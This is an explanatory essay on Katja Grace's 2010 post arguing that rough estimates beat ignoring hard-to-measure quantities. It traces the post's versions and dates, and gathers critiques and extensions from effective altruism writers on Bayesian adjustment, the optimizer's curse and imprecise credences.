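# Katja Grace's "Estimation is the best we have": the case for rough numbers

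## The essay, its examples and its history

"Estimation Is the Best We Have" is a short essay that Katja Grace posted on her blog, Meteuphoric, in December 2010. In arguments about ethics and policy, people often reject a proposal because it depends on a quantity that is hard to measure. Grace argues that if the quantity is what people care about, even a poor estimate is better than leaving it out. The essay later became introductory reading for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

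Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research project on questions relevant to forecasting artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Katja Grace*, the biographical page on her website. She later surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers about the future of their field, the largest survey of its kind, according to TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024).

### The argument Grace attacks

Grace states the argument she opposes in general form. Someone makes a proposal, P, that relies on a quantity, X. A critic replies that P arrogantly assumes people can measure X, when X is hard to measure and may even change with other factors. The critic concludes that we shouldn't do P.

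Grace starts with a case in which the critic is right. Suppose someone proposes measuring short distances by triangulation, which means sighting an object from two points a known distance apart, measuring the angle at each, and calculating the distance by trigonometry. The angles are awkward to measure and are needed only to find the distance, so a tape measure is better because it gives the distance directly.

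Her complaint is about people who reason the same way when X is the whole point of the activity, or a large part of it. Then they have no equivalent of the tape measure to use instead. A critic who ignores X still has to choose, and the choice will still affect X. Grace argues that if the aim is to make X as close to three as possible, nobody can do better by ignoring X, however bad their best estimate of what X will be under different conditions. Much of the essay's logic depends on her reply to anyone who claims to have a method that does well on X without estimating it. She says that if they expect the method to beat their best estimate, they already believe they have a better way of estimating X.

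### Estimates, stated and unstated

The critic in the template talks about measuring X, but Grace's answer is about estimating it. An *estimate* is a best guess at a quantity, however uncertain. Nobody can measure today how long tomorrow's drive to the airport will take, but anyone who has made the trip a few times can estimate it. If they state the guess as a number or a range ("forty to sixty minutes"), it is an *explicit estimate*. When a choice relies on an unstated view about a quantity, that view is an *implicit estimate*. A traveller who leaves the house two hours early out of habit has acted on one, and may be unable to say what it was.

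A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 90% sure they locked the front door has a credence of 0.9 that it is locked. *Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a raffle ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £50 and otherwise wins nothing, its expected value is 0.01 × £50, or 50 pence, so someone who pays £1 for it loses 50 pence on average.

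The raffle odds are easy to work out because the buyer can count the tickets. Under *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Parents who wonder which skills will earn their newborn a living in forty years are in something like that position, because they have neither the odds nor an agreed account of how the economy will change by then.

### The cases

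Grace's first example is utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Critics often say that nobody can tell whether an action increases total wellbeing, or by how much, and that people should therefore follow some other moral strategy, such as an intuitive deontology (an ethics of duties and rules). Grace replies that if the utilitarian is right about what has value, the difficulty of doing the sums perfectly is no reason to abandon the goal. In her view, people willing to make only a limited effort should then use it to estimate as accurately as they can, rather than follow a strategy that is "more random with regard to the goal".

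That argument doesn't address anyone who thinks keeping a promise matters for its own sake. It also assumes that rules are the more random option, which a utilitarian could well dispute. Ordinary rules against lying and theft may reflect a lot of accumulated experience about what makes people miserable, possibly more than one tired person's arithmetic does.

In the next example, a chief executive tells the shareholders that it is impossible to know exactly how much each action will increase the company's value, and suggests making sure that meetings end on time instead. The example works because everyone agrees on the goal, and because punctual meetings are easy to check but have little to do with it. The shareholders also never asked for exactness. But a listed company has a share price, which gives its managers a rough and frequent check on their guesses, and nobody trying to raise the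 welfare of the world has anything comparable. So the example shows that a lack of exact knowledge is a bad reason to give up on a goal, but it doesn't show that estimates of welfare are nearly as good as estimates of company value.

Grace next discusses attention span. Some people argue that because attention spans vary between activities, there is no such thing as an attention span, and so no point in trying to lengthen it. She suggests that some arguments about intelligence arguably have the same form: people are good at different things, so there is no such thing as intelligence, and nobody should try to measure or improve it. These two examples fit the template less well than the others, because the critic doubts that X is a single quantity at all. That is a stronger claim than that X is hard to measure, and pointing out that X is important does not answer it. Grace could reply that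 a quantity may vary with circumstances and still be real, as heart rate does, but she gives no argument about either example.

Grace spends longer on the risk of nuclear war. Analysts can estimate this risk using probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways that something could go wrong, assign a probability to each step, and combine these into an overall figure. Grace reports that some people call this impossibly difficult because forecasters are often wrong and may overlook some contingencies. They would rather decide how well to prepare for a nuclear war by considering scenarios qualitatively.

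Grace concedes more to this critic than to any other. She writes that the position might be defensible, because people's intuitions could be better at assessing probabilities during some other activity than when people think about the probabilities directly. But as of 2010, she had not heard anyone offer evidence for this. Even if it were true, she argues, it would probably make sense to convert the qualitative assessments into numbers and combine them with information from other sources, instead of discarding the numbers. She cites no research on either side, and a sceptic could fairly ask for evidence that the explicit numbers do better.

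Nuclear war is the closest the essay comes to present-day disputes about catastrophic risk. Grace does not mention AI or human extinction in it, though she wrote about AI elsewhere on her blog. *Novel opinions*, a page of one-line summaries of her posts, includes her view that a large, sudden jump in AI capability is unlikely.

The last case is futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Citizens would vote on goals, expressed as an agreed measure of national welfare, and betting markets would determine policy. Traders would bet on how welfare would turn out with and without a given law, and the law would pass if market prices indicated higher welfare with it. People complain that estimating what the public wants, so that laws can provide it, would be impossibly difficult. Grace answers that any system of government needs some representation of what people want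 if it is not to be hellish. At present a large organisation of virtually unknown people makes those estimates implicitly, in a messy and unknown way, while doing other things. She thinks this is probably no more accurate than asking people what they want.

Grace again offers no evidence for "probably", but her underlying observation is harder to dismiss. Those who prefer the existing arrangement seem to think it avoids the measurement problem, when on her account it estimates welfare very poorly. She ends by asking whether people really believe they have avoided the problem, or whether they "just feel uneasy making public judgments under uncertainty about anything important". In *Novel opinions* she reduces the essay to the single point that people denounce a proposal because the relevant feature is hard to estimate, and then prefer methods that must still estimate it indirectly. She calls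 this position irrational there, without the allowance she made for the people with their nuclear scenarios.

### The earlier post on the value of a life

Grace notes in the essay that she had already criticised this kind of argument in the narrower setting of putting a value on human life. In an earlier post, "Is valuing life undervaluing it?", she argues against people who object to anyone placing a value on a life, and identifies three alternatives to a finite value.

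Grace points out that any positive finite value for human life equals the value of some vast number of toilet rolls. Someone who cannot accept that must give life either no value or infinite value. People usually suspect those who do such calculations of giving it no value. If any amount of human life is infinitely valuable, the universe can't get any better as long as one person is alive, and there is no reason to save anyone else. People also couldn't justify a car trip or a plate of nachos, since each trades a slight risk of death for some enjoyment.

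The remaining option is to hold that a life has a high but finite value, refuse to use that value in calculations, and rely instead on rules about dignity, honour or charity beginning at home. Grace says that this "effectively does make human life worthless", because the value of the life is no longer weighed against the decision-maker's emotions and the local culture.

That last step goes too far. Holm, in *The Contested Value of Life*, observes that people sometimes set the value of a life explicitly, even in money, but much more often set it implicitly, through a rule or an allocation of resources from which others can work the value out. If a council puts a crossing outside every school, its spending implies a value, possibly a generous one, even though no councillor has named a figure. But people who follow such rules lack consistency, since the value implied outside the school may be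 fifty times the value implied at the hospital, and nobody will notice until somebody divides the spending by the lives saved. Grace is more careful on this point in the 2010 essay, where she treats people who decline to calculate as making a poor estimate. In the earlier post, she treated them as making none.

### Versions and dates

The essay circulates in versions with different examples. The copy on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, has every case described above. The copy on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, includes utilitarianism, attention span and intelligence but stops before the paragraph on futarchy. The copy on the website of 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good, omits futarchy, attention span and intelligence, and replaces utilitarianism with "cost-benefit approaches to doing good".

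The original argument applies if the utilitarian is correct about value, while the reworded 80,000 Hours version applies to anyone who mainly wants to make lives go better, or at least wants less extreme suffering. Many people who give to charity would agree to that without accepting a moral theory. But the shorter version omits the passage on government, where Grace says most clearly that refusing to estimate usually means estimating badly and out of sight.

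Carey (2015) reprinted a fourth version of the essay in *The Effective Altruism Handbook*, with the cost-benefit wording and further light editing. This version contains an error in the passage on nuclear war. The critics of probabilistic risk assessment now want to analyse scenarios "quantitatively", whereas Grace had written that they want to do something qualitative. The error reverses their position, and the sentences that follow no longer make sense.

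Two records date the original essay to December 2010. LessWrong (2010) lists it in its archive under 20 December, and a footnote by Carey gives the month and a blog address that contains the same day. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography instead lists the work as Grace (2023), *Estimation is the best we have*, published by 80,000 Hours on 16 August 2023, although the entry's web address contains the year 2011.

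The 80,000 Hours wording must be older than its 2023 date, because the handbook printed nearly the same text eight years earlier. The 80,000 Hours version also keeps some of Grace's longer original sentences that the handbook trimmed, which suggests that it is the older of the two. Perhaps somebody moved or updated the web page in 2023. The organisation might have first reprinted the essay in 2011, since it was founded in February of that year, but this is a guess. The date to cite for the essay itself is 20 December 2010.

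Grace's essay drew little attention at the time, and the copy on LessWrong shows no votes or comments. Four days later, the blogger Scott Alexander's "Efficient Charity: Do Unto Others..." appeared on the same site and drew 170 votes and 322 comments. In the EA Forum's sequence "Introduction to Effective Altruism", Grace's essay comes right after Alexander's and just before a post on the top charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommended for the 2013 giving season. The forum's archive dates its copy of Alexander's essay to 3 September 2013, so the sequence was probably assembled that autumn or later.

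Carey used a similar order. Grace's essay is chapter 8 of the handbook, in the part on evaluating charities, and chapter 9 is GiveWell's list for 2014. In that chapter, GiveWell's "best guess" is that insecticide-treated bednets are a better use of money than handing out cash by a factor of five to ten, "subject to substantial uncertainty". Grace's essay began as a blog post about a bad argument in general, but in the handbook it serves as a preface to specific rough numbers that people were about to rely on when giving away millions of dollars.

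## The argument step by step

Grace does not set her argument out formally, but it breaks into four steps:

1. X is what we want.
2. A strategy is worth choosing only if we expect it to do well on X.
3. Expecting a strategy to do well on X is already an estimate of X.
4. So no strategy that we have reason to choose ignores X.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The easiest to reject is the claim that X is what we want. Grace applies her argument wherever X is the whole point of an activity or a large part of it, but when X is only a large part, other aims matter too. A couple choosing a flat can't gain by ignoring the commute if that is all they care about. If they also want somewhere quiet, they might reasonably accept a longer commute, and the four steps don't determine how much longer. A critic could also decline to form any expectation about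 X and choose on other grounds, but would have to defend doing so.

Grace is right that expecting a result means estimating it, but she concludes too much from this. A cook who follows a recipe from a trusted book expects a good cake. That is an estimate, though a limited one, since she may have no idea how the cake would turn out in a hotter oven. By Grace's reasoning, a cook who trusts the recipe over her own best guess must think she has a better way of estimating how cakes will turn out. But she may believe only that she has a better way of making a good one. Still, her trust in the book is a belief about how its cakes will turn out, so she should stop using it if they keep coming out flat.

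### Three pieces of advice

The essay can be read as advising people to keep caring about X when it is hard to measure, to use whatever information they have about it, and to write their estimate down as a number. The four steps support the advice to keep caring. They also support using information, because someone whose choice depends on an expectation about X will usually want to base that expectation on everything they know. But numbers don't appear in any of the steps, and we would need evidence about people to know whether they choose better after writing one down.

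Organisations can rely heavily on information without starting from a number. GiveWell (2013) said that for high-stakes decisions it considered a wide range of options, narrowed them in stages with the best heuristics it could find, and used discussion to identify questions that were important and possible to investigate. Its staff then wrote up the answers and discussed everything again before deciding. None of these stages requires anyone to state an estimate, although GiveWell does publish estimates.

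Cold Takes' *The Bayesian Mindset* describes choosing by expected value as an ideal, but notes that people can rarely write out every number it requires.

In her passage on nuclear war, Grace allows that intuition might do better than numbers, which partly concedes that the case for numbers needs evidence. If it does, the analysts who prefer qualitative scenarios could care about the risk, use everything they know about it, and still be right not to begin with numbers. Her fallback is to convert their verdicts into numbers afterwards. This is sensible if little is lost in the process, but she gives no reason to expect that.

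### Why free information should help

The advice to use information has a mathematical counterpart. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, as judged by the person making it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

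Good imagined someone who must choose one act, *a*, without knowing which of several hypotheses, H₁, H₂ and so on, is true. Before choosing, they can make a free observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. P stands for their credences, and *u*(*a*, Hᵢ) for the value of an act if Hᵢ is true. Good assumed that they update their credences correctly on whatever they observe and then choose the act with the highest expected value. His result is that

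Σₖ maxₐ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) *u*(*a*, Hᵢ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) *u*(*a*, Hᵢ).

The left side is the expected value of looking and then choosing the best act for each result. The right side is the expected value of choosing a single act without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has looked can still choose the act they would have chosen without looking, and will switch only if the result makes another act seem better. The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result.

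This argument covers new information, but Grace's critics are ignoring information they already have. Good's answer, as Torsell explains, is that people can treat their existing evidence as a record, and consulting that record is itself a free observation.

Suppose someone wants X to be 3, as in Grace's example, and has a machine with two settings whose labels have worn off. One setting puts X at 3 and the other at 5. If they pick at random, they will be exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so their expected miss is 1. Now suppose a passer-by offers a hint about which setting is which. If the passer-by is right 60% of the time, following the hint gives an expected miss of 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. If the passer-by is right only 40% of the time, the expected miss is 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, which is worse than picking at random.

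Good's theorem still holds here, because someone who knew that the hint was right only 40% of the time would do the opposite of what the passer-by suggested and bring the miss back down to 0.8. But someone who mistakes a 40% hint for a 60% one will expect a miss of 0.8 and get 1.2. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing how good the hint is. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a racing tip. The gambler doesn't have to think the tipster is reliable, but must have some opinion about how reliable the tipster is, and even then the tip may mislead.

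So Grace's claim that nobody can do better by ignoring X, however bad their best estimate, is true only of the results people can expect when they choose. They may in fact do better by ignoring X, because a person's best estimate can be worse than a coin toss without their knowing it.

Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which looking makes things worse even in expectation. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a glance fixes the position only to within one place on either side. A gambler can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. Before looking, each bet is worth 50 cents, so the gambler should refuse both. Suppose the hand is at 52. The glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 open, and two of those are odd, so the gambler now thinks odd is about 67% likely, pays 60 cents and loses. The gambler would buy the losing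 bet at every other position too, and can foresee this before looking, but can't correct for it because they can't tell which three positions the glance has left open.

Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work like this. The clock example is contrived, but many people with a hunch about something like nuclear war couldn't say exactly what it rests on, which makes any bias in it hard to correct.

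### Rules and calculation

A utilitarian might produce more welfare by following fixed rules than by calculating. Suppose telling the truth is best in 95 cases out of 100. Someone who always tells the truth will go wrong five times. Someone who works out each case separately might spot three of the five exceptions but wrongly decide to lie in ten other cases, making twelve mistakes.

Both people judge an outcome by how much welfare it contains, but they use different methods to decide what to do. Philosophers call the standard for judging outcomes a criterion of rightness and the method of deciding a decision procedure. Grace's argument is much stronger on the standard than on the method. She is recommending a method when she advises utilitarians to put their limited effort into being as accurate as they can, but her argument cannot show that case-by-case accuracy is the best use of that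 effort.

The person who always tells the truth still cares about X. If asked why she follows the rule, she will say that five mistakes are fewer than twelve, which is an estimate of how each method affects welfare. Grace could fairly point out that in real life nobody has counted the mistakes, so her choice of rule rests on a rough estimate, probably one she has never stated.

The example is a stronger objection to the advice to use whatever information one has. Anyone following the rule ignores some details of their case that matter. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because Good assumed a person who interprets every fact correctly, without time or effort. People who are tired, or who would gain from the lie, don't fit that assumption. They may do better to use their information once, when they choose the rule, and to reconsider the rule only when they have strong evidence against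 it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2024), in *Good Judgment with Numbers*, accepts much of this while defending the use of numbers. He thinks people should trust reliable heuristics over error-prone individual calculations, and he rejects elaborate arguments for stealing money to give it away. If a rough calculation recommends theft, he takes that as a sign that it has left something out.

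### When separate estimates mislead

Paul Christiano (2013), in *Estimates vs. Head to head comparisons*, raised a problem that affects even careful and honest estimators. Two analysts, Alice and Bob, have to choose between two projects that both reduce carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much carbon project X will save and multiplies that by her estimate of how much good saving a tonne does. Bob does the same for project Y, and they choose the project with the higher result.

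Suppose X saves 110 tonnes and Y saves 100. Alice values each tonne at 0.8 units of good and Bob values it at 1.0. Alice reports 88 for X and Bob reports 100 for Y, so they choose Y. But a tonne saved by X does as much good as a tonne saved by Y, so X is better as long as saving a tonne does some good. They would have chosen X if they had compared the tonnes directly.

Christiano accepts that Alice and Bob could solve their problem by reading each other's work and agreeing on a value per tonne. But someone comparing a health programme with an education programme may find no step that the two estimates share, even though both depend on uncertain views about how poor countries develop. Correcting for all the hidden connections would take more reasoning than anyone can do. A single analyst has the same problem, because people who estimate the same thing twice tend to give two different answers.

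In the comments, a reader pointed out that the expected value of X minus Y is positive exactly when X has the higher expected value, so a rational agent should make the same choice either way. Christiano agreed that this holds for probabilities that are fully consistent with each other, but said no real reasoner has such probabilities. Another reader wrote a short program that made separate noisy estimates of the differences between three equal quantities. The three differences should have added up to zero, but in the run the reader reported, they added up to −0.424.

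Alice and Bob care about the right thing and still go wrong, so the example doesn't count against the advice to keep caring about X. It arguably supports the advice to use whatever information one has, since they overlooked that a tonne is worth the same whichever option it comes from. It does count against a common way of following the advice to state numbers, in which people value each option separately and pick the highest total. The better method uses numbers only for tonnes. It discards the estimate of a tonne's value because, although that value matters, the estimate is too noisy to help. Christiano had often dismissed advice to ignore an estimate with very wide error bars, but he concludes that it may sometimes be right.

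Direct comparison has limits too. As another commenter noted, the two projects will usually differ in cost. If X costs £500 more than Y, the analysts must decide whether ten extra tonnes are worth £500, so they need a value for a tonne after all.

### "The best we have" as a way to end a discussion

By 2014 people were using Grace's title as a phrase in arguments. In a critique of effective altruism that year, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt complained that someone would make a bold claim, offer a rough justification when challenged, and add that "estimation is the best we have". He called this a conversation-stopper. He said that the person could often have easily done some background reading, and that to an outsider they seemed to prefer the fun of speculating to doing research.

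His examples included figures for the cost of saving a life. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer had put it at $200, and by 2011 that was clearly wrong. GiveWell later estimated about $1,600 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and warned that the figure would probably go up. By 2022 it had risen to about $5,500. Someone who defended the $200 figure as the best available in 2009 may have been right, but more research was possible, and it raised the estimate more than twentyfold.

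This is a complaint about how people used the essay, and Grace's argument doesn't justify that use. If the estimate matters because X matters, an easy chance to improve it matters too, for the reason Good gave. But the title doesn't clearly distinguish the best estimate anyone has today from the best they could have after a week in a library. One respondent who disputed most of Steinhardt's critique agreed with him about this.

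Ben Kuhn, in *Effective altruism and quantitative estimates*, made a related point about an attempt to estimate the value of joining protests. He thought the answer could be anywhere from barely worth doing to so valuable that everyone should spend all their time on it. He wanted evidence that mass protest works at all before anyone multiplied large benefits by small probabilities. But he allowed that a calculation can sometimes set an upper limit on the benefit. The researcher Carl Shulman had calculated that even if the Black Lives Matter protests prevented every death from police shootings for a decade, they would save only about 10,000 lives.

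Shulman defended explicit estimates in the discussion of Steinhardt's critique. He wanted more of them, detailed enough to show their assumptions, so that other people could challenge each part. A list of pros and cons leaves too much room for disagreement about how strong each item is. Writing the numbers down also sometimes forces people to notice large holes in their own argument. These benefits don't depend on the final figure being accurate, so this is a better case for stating numbers than the one in Grace's essay.

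He also argued that people's choices imply quantities even when they state none. Suppose a donor's employer will match gifts to charity A but not to charity B. A £100 gift would bring A £200 or B £100, so the donor should choose B only if each pound does at least twice as much good there. A donor who stays vague avoids looking foolish, but the right choice still depends on that factor of two. Shulman added that people should report how uncertain their inputs are and how well their past estimates have done. Another commenter agreed that lists of pros and cons are vague, but asked for recent cases in which explicit estimates had proved useful, saying that success stories were hard to think of.

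### Refusing to quantify

Chappell later restated Grace's position more strongly in a post called "Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think (about trade-offs)". He had given $1,000 to a charity that tries to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp, and he was answering people who say that nobody can precisely quantify or compare such things. He argued that everyone has to make trade-offs, and that large trade-offs require comparisons of scale. In his view, the realistic alternative to numbers is gut feeling, and because few people have any gut feeling about shrimp, the shrimp would count for nothing.

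Grace accused her opponents of estimating badly. Chappell argues that some of them in effect give zero weight to what they don't estimate. He has a point about shrimp, but many people who never calculate still give weight to strangers and animals, out of religious duty or a habit of giving.

The commenter titotal objected that a quantified analysis is often indistinguishable from one based on gut feeling, because the analyst has just attached a number to the feeling. Titotal argued that it was reasonable to strongly prefer estimates backed by very good evidence, such as reviews of randomised trials. Chappell agreed that people shouldn't trust numbers blindly, and said that marking down a weakly supported estimate was one reasonable way to act on titotal's concern. He was arguing against the objection that some values can't be quantified even in principle.

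That reply leaves Chappell with a strong case against people who refuse all comparison, but a much weaker one against people who have seen the numbers and don't trust them. A third commenter gave a better defence of made-up figures: critics can attack a feeling more easily once it has a number attached.

Rough numbers help more when the gap between the options is larger. In *Good Judgment with Numbers*, Chappell compares training a guide dog for $50,000 with treating someone for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, for $50. These costs differ by a factor of 1,000, so an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten wouldn't change the decision. Alice and Bob's projects differed by only a tenth, so a modest disagreement about the value of a tonne was enough to reverse their choice.

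### Grace's later remarks

Grace returned to the subject in 2022 in *Dealing with our "groupstruckness" and "boundedness"*, an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. The show notes include the question of which decisions people should quantify but usually don't, and which they quantify but shouldn't. Neither Grace nor the host, Spencer Greenberg, gave a list. She was much more sympathetic to people who dislike numbers than she had been in 2010.

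Grace began with the premise that nobody can maximise expected value, because that would mean predicting the consequences of every possible action. People have to work with a few options at a time. When Greenberg suggested settling on principles in advance, Grace agreed that people save effort by doing the calculation once when the same considerations keep coming up.

Grace's best guess was that people dislike quantification because any metric leaves things out, and those who pursue it hard lose whatever it omits. She wanted to take the dislike seriously but wasn't sure what followed from it. Greenberg said he tracked several imperfect indicators of how a product was doing, and Grace asked whether one could combine them in a weighted sum. He thought the total would mislead people, and she said she could imagine it going badly.

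When they talked about friendship, Grace suggested that people feel wary of a friend who calculates because calculating is a sign that affection doesn't motivate the friend. She then distinguished being calculating from having a goal. Someone could try to do whatever is best for the world and rely on their sense of what will go well to decide what that is. Grace said she felt better about people who care about the world in this way and use what they know about it without ever stating a number.

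Grace still hoped to train that sense. She imagined an automated game that would repeatedly ask her to choose between options and flag inconsistent answers. Greenberg objected that the game couldn't show whether her choices were good. Grace thought she would still do better with it than with her untrained judgement.

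## Objections from deep uncertainty

People who care about the right quantity and use everything they know about it can still object to acting on a rough number. They may say that a very rough number deserves very little weight, or that sometimes no single number is justified. Someone can accept the first objection and still think everybody should act on a best guess.

### How much weight a rough number deserves

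GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, is about donors who multiply several guesses together and give to whichever charity comes out highest. These donors usually admit that the result is rough, but they treat it as the expected value because, they say, it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky says that by this reasoning, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should walk on if they make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

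He compares a restaurant that averages 5 stars over three reviews with one that averages 4.75 over 200. Most people would trust the second more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, which was then 3.66 stars. The same adjustment would give the restaurants 3.97 and 4.70 stars.

The imaginary reviews act as a *prior*, which is what one believed about a quantity before seeing a new estimate of it. Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei had worked out for GiveWell. It assumes that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate is *e* with an error of standard deviation *t*, then

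adjusted mean = (*m*/*s*² + *e*/*t*²) ÷ (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²).

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Karnofsky takes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the prior and the estimate count equally and the answer is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the estimate has a hundredth of the prior's weight and the answer is about 0.1.

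He applies this to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. A donor who relies on raw expected value might think the threat 99.99% likely to be empty and still pay, because a large enough threat makes up for any such discount. Karnofsky assumes instead that the error in a wild claim is as large as the claim itself. A claim of size X is then worth X/(X² + 1), which falls as X rises above 1. It is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100.

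That result depends a lot on the shape of the prior. Carl Shulman pointed out that no evidence could convince someone with a bell-curve prior that one charity was 100 times as good as another already in the top tenth. Yet smallpox vaccination probably did 100 times as much good as typical charity. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold such a prior about lives saved, and suggested putting the bell curve on the logarithm of the benefit, which allows charities to differ by large factors. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose group Giving What We Can was one of Karnofsky's targets, thought this still gave too little probability to successes like smallpox vaccination, and none to charities that do harm.

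Karnofsky thinks people usually have to make the adjustment by judgement, because they can't write down a good prior. It is unclear whether a donor should compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and nobody has the averages for any of these groups. One reader, David Barry, showed how much the choice of prior matters. He started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and supposed that 95% of charities working on the disease spend more than that per life saved. If the middle 95% of those charities differ in cost by a factor of up to 10,000, a typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of only ten, it spends about $260.

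Karnofsky's prior came from far more experience than he could list, and he thought a formal version, limited to what he could name and justify, might be much less accurate. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others argue with it. He admitted that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

### Checking from many angles

In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky described an alternative to refining a formal cost-effectiveness estimate. He again assumed that each rough estimate X has an error as large as X. A single estimate then never gives an adjusted value above 0.5, however high the estimate is. If K independent estimates agree on X, the adjusted value is KX/(X² + K). When X is 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1 with one estimate, about 0.4 with four, and 5 with a hundred.

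GiveWell's staff looked for places where a charity's account of itself might be false, and counted each check it passed as further evidence. Karnofsky compared this to investigative journalism. He didn't suggest doing a hundred calculations instead, because different calculations of a charity's cost-effectiveness tend to share the same data and simplifications. Among charities that looked cost-effective enough, the staff looked for the strongest evidence instead of ranking them by estimated cost-effectiveness.

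So GiveWell still needed an estimate, if only to rule out charities that would do little good even if everything they said was true.

### The optimizer's curse

Rough estimates cause more trouble when people choose the highest of many. The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, a tendency Smith and Winkler named in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose a donor compares ten charities that are each worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. No single estimate is biased, but a few will be high by luck, and the highest will average about 1.5. The donor picks that charity, expects 1.5 and gets 0. With three charities, the average disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007 after correcting an error in their simulations.

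Their remedy, "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust every estimate towards a prior before choosing. If all the estimates are equally rough and have the same prior, the adjustment makes the donor less hopeful but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the ranking when some estimates are rougher than others. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 6 with a standard error of 3 falls to 0.6, while an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 1 falls only to 1.5.

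Chris Smith, who worked on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for about two and a half years, doubts that donors can usually apply this remedy. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), Smith says it may work very well for an organisation with long records of its predictions and results. Most donors have no such records, and many of the causes they consider are new. Treating every outcome as equally likely doesn't solve this, because not knowing the probabilities is different from knowing that they are equal. When Smith tried to estimate the chance that someone would emulate a whole brain on a computer within a lifetime, the estimate went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and then to a compromise of 1 in 1,000.

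Chris Smith also finds Karnofsky's position odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula. If Karnofsky can't do the calculation, perhaps his intuition isn't a prior.

Donors can sometimes learn a prior from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that treats the options as members of one group. If the estimates for ten bednet programmes vary no more than their errors would explain, the donor has little reason to think that the programmes differ. But the donor must know roughly how large the errors are, and the options must be similar enough to group together, so the method won't help much in comparing bednets with research on brain emulation.

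### Discounting is a way of estimating

Grace has a good reply to all of this: someone who cuts an estimate from 10 to 0.1 is still estimating X, but with more information. Even a donor who discards the rough figure relies on a belief about how much good charities usually do, which is also an estimate of X. Ord made a similar point in the comments on Karnofsky's 2011 post, arguing that Karnofsky's criticism of using raw figures was compatible with the goal of maximising expected value.

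Amodei thought this reply missed something. He read Karnofsky as accepting the goal but holding that explicit expected-value calculations are usually misleading in practice, and that heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable. This view challenges Grace's advice to write numbers down, but not her advice to keep caring about X. Karnofsky supports his view with GiveWell's experience that the longer its staff examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. That is a good reason to distrust first estimates, but he gives no comparison showing that intuition does better.

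### When no single number seems justified

If Chris Smith is right that some intuitions are not priors, there may be nothing to average a rough estimate with. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. Smith sees a spectrum between the two, with a fair coin at one end, a forecast of petrol prices somewhere in the middle, and at the other end an atheist who gives God a 2% chance of existing and can't explain why it isn't 4% or 0.5%.

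Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a view close to Grace's. Chris Smith quotes him as saying that the kind of uncertainty doesn't matter, because people have to turn all of it into a credence to act.

Philosophers who disagree often use *imprecise credences*, which represent a degree of belief with a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Jesse Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, asks the reader to imagine a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that precision silly. Clifton concludes that they already accept that a belief can be too precise, leaving only the question of how imprecise it should be in a given case.

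Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that people don't always have to settle on one number. The main example is someone deciding whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would make a global catastrophe less likely. A pause might give researchers time to make AI safe, but it might also come too early to help, or give less careful developers time to catch up. After a lot of thought, this person can't say which effect is more likely, but doesn't think they are equally likely either. If forced to guess, the person would say that a pause helps. DiGiovanni thinks adopting that guess as a belief would be arbitrary, explaining in a later comment that "you pick one precise credence over many others for no reason".

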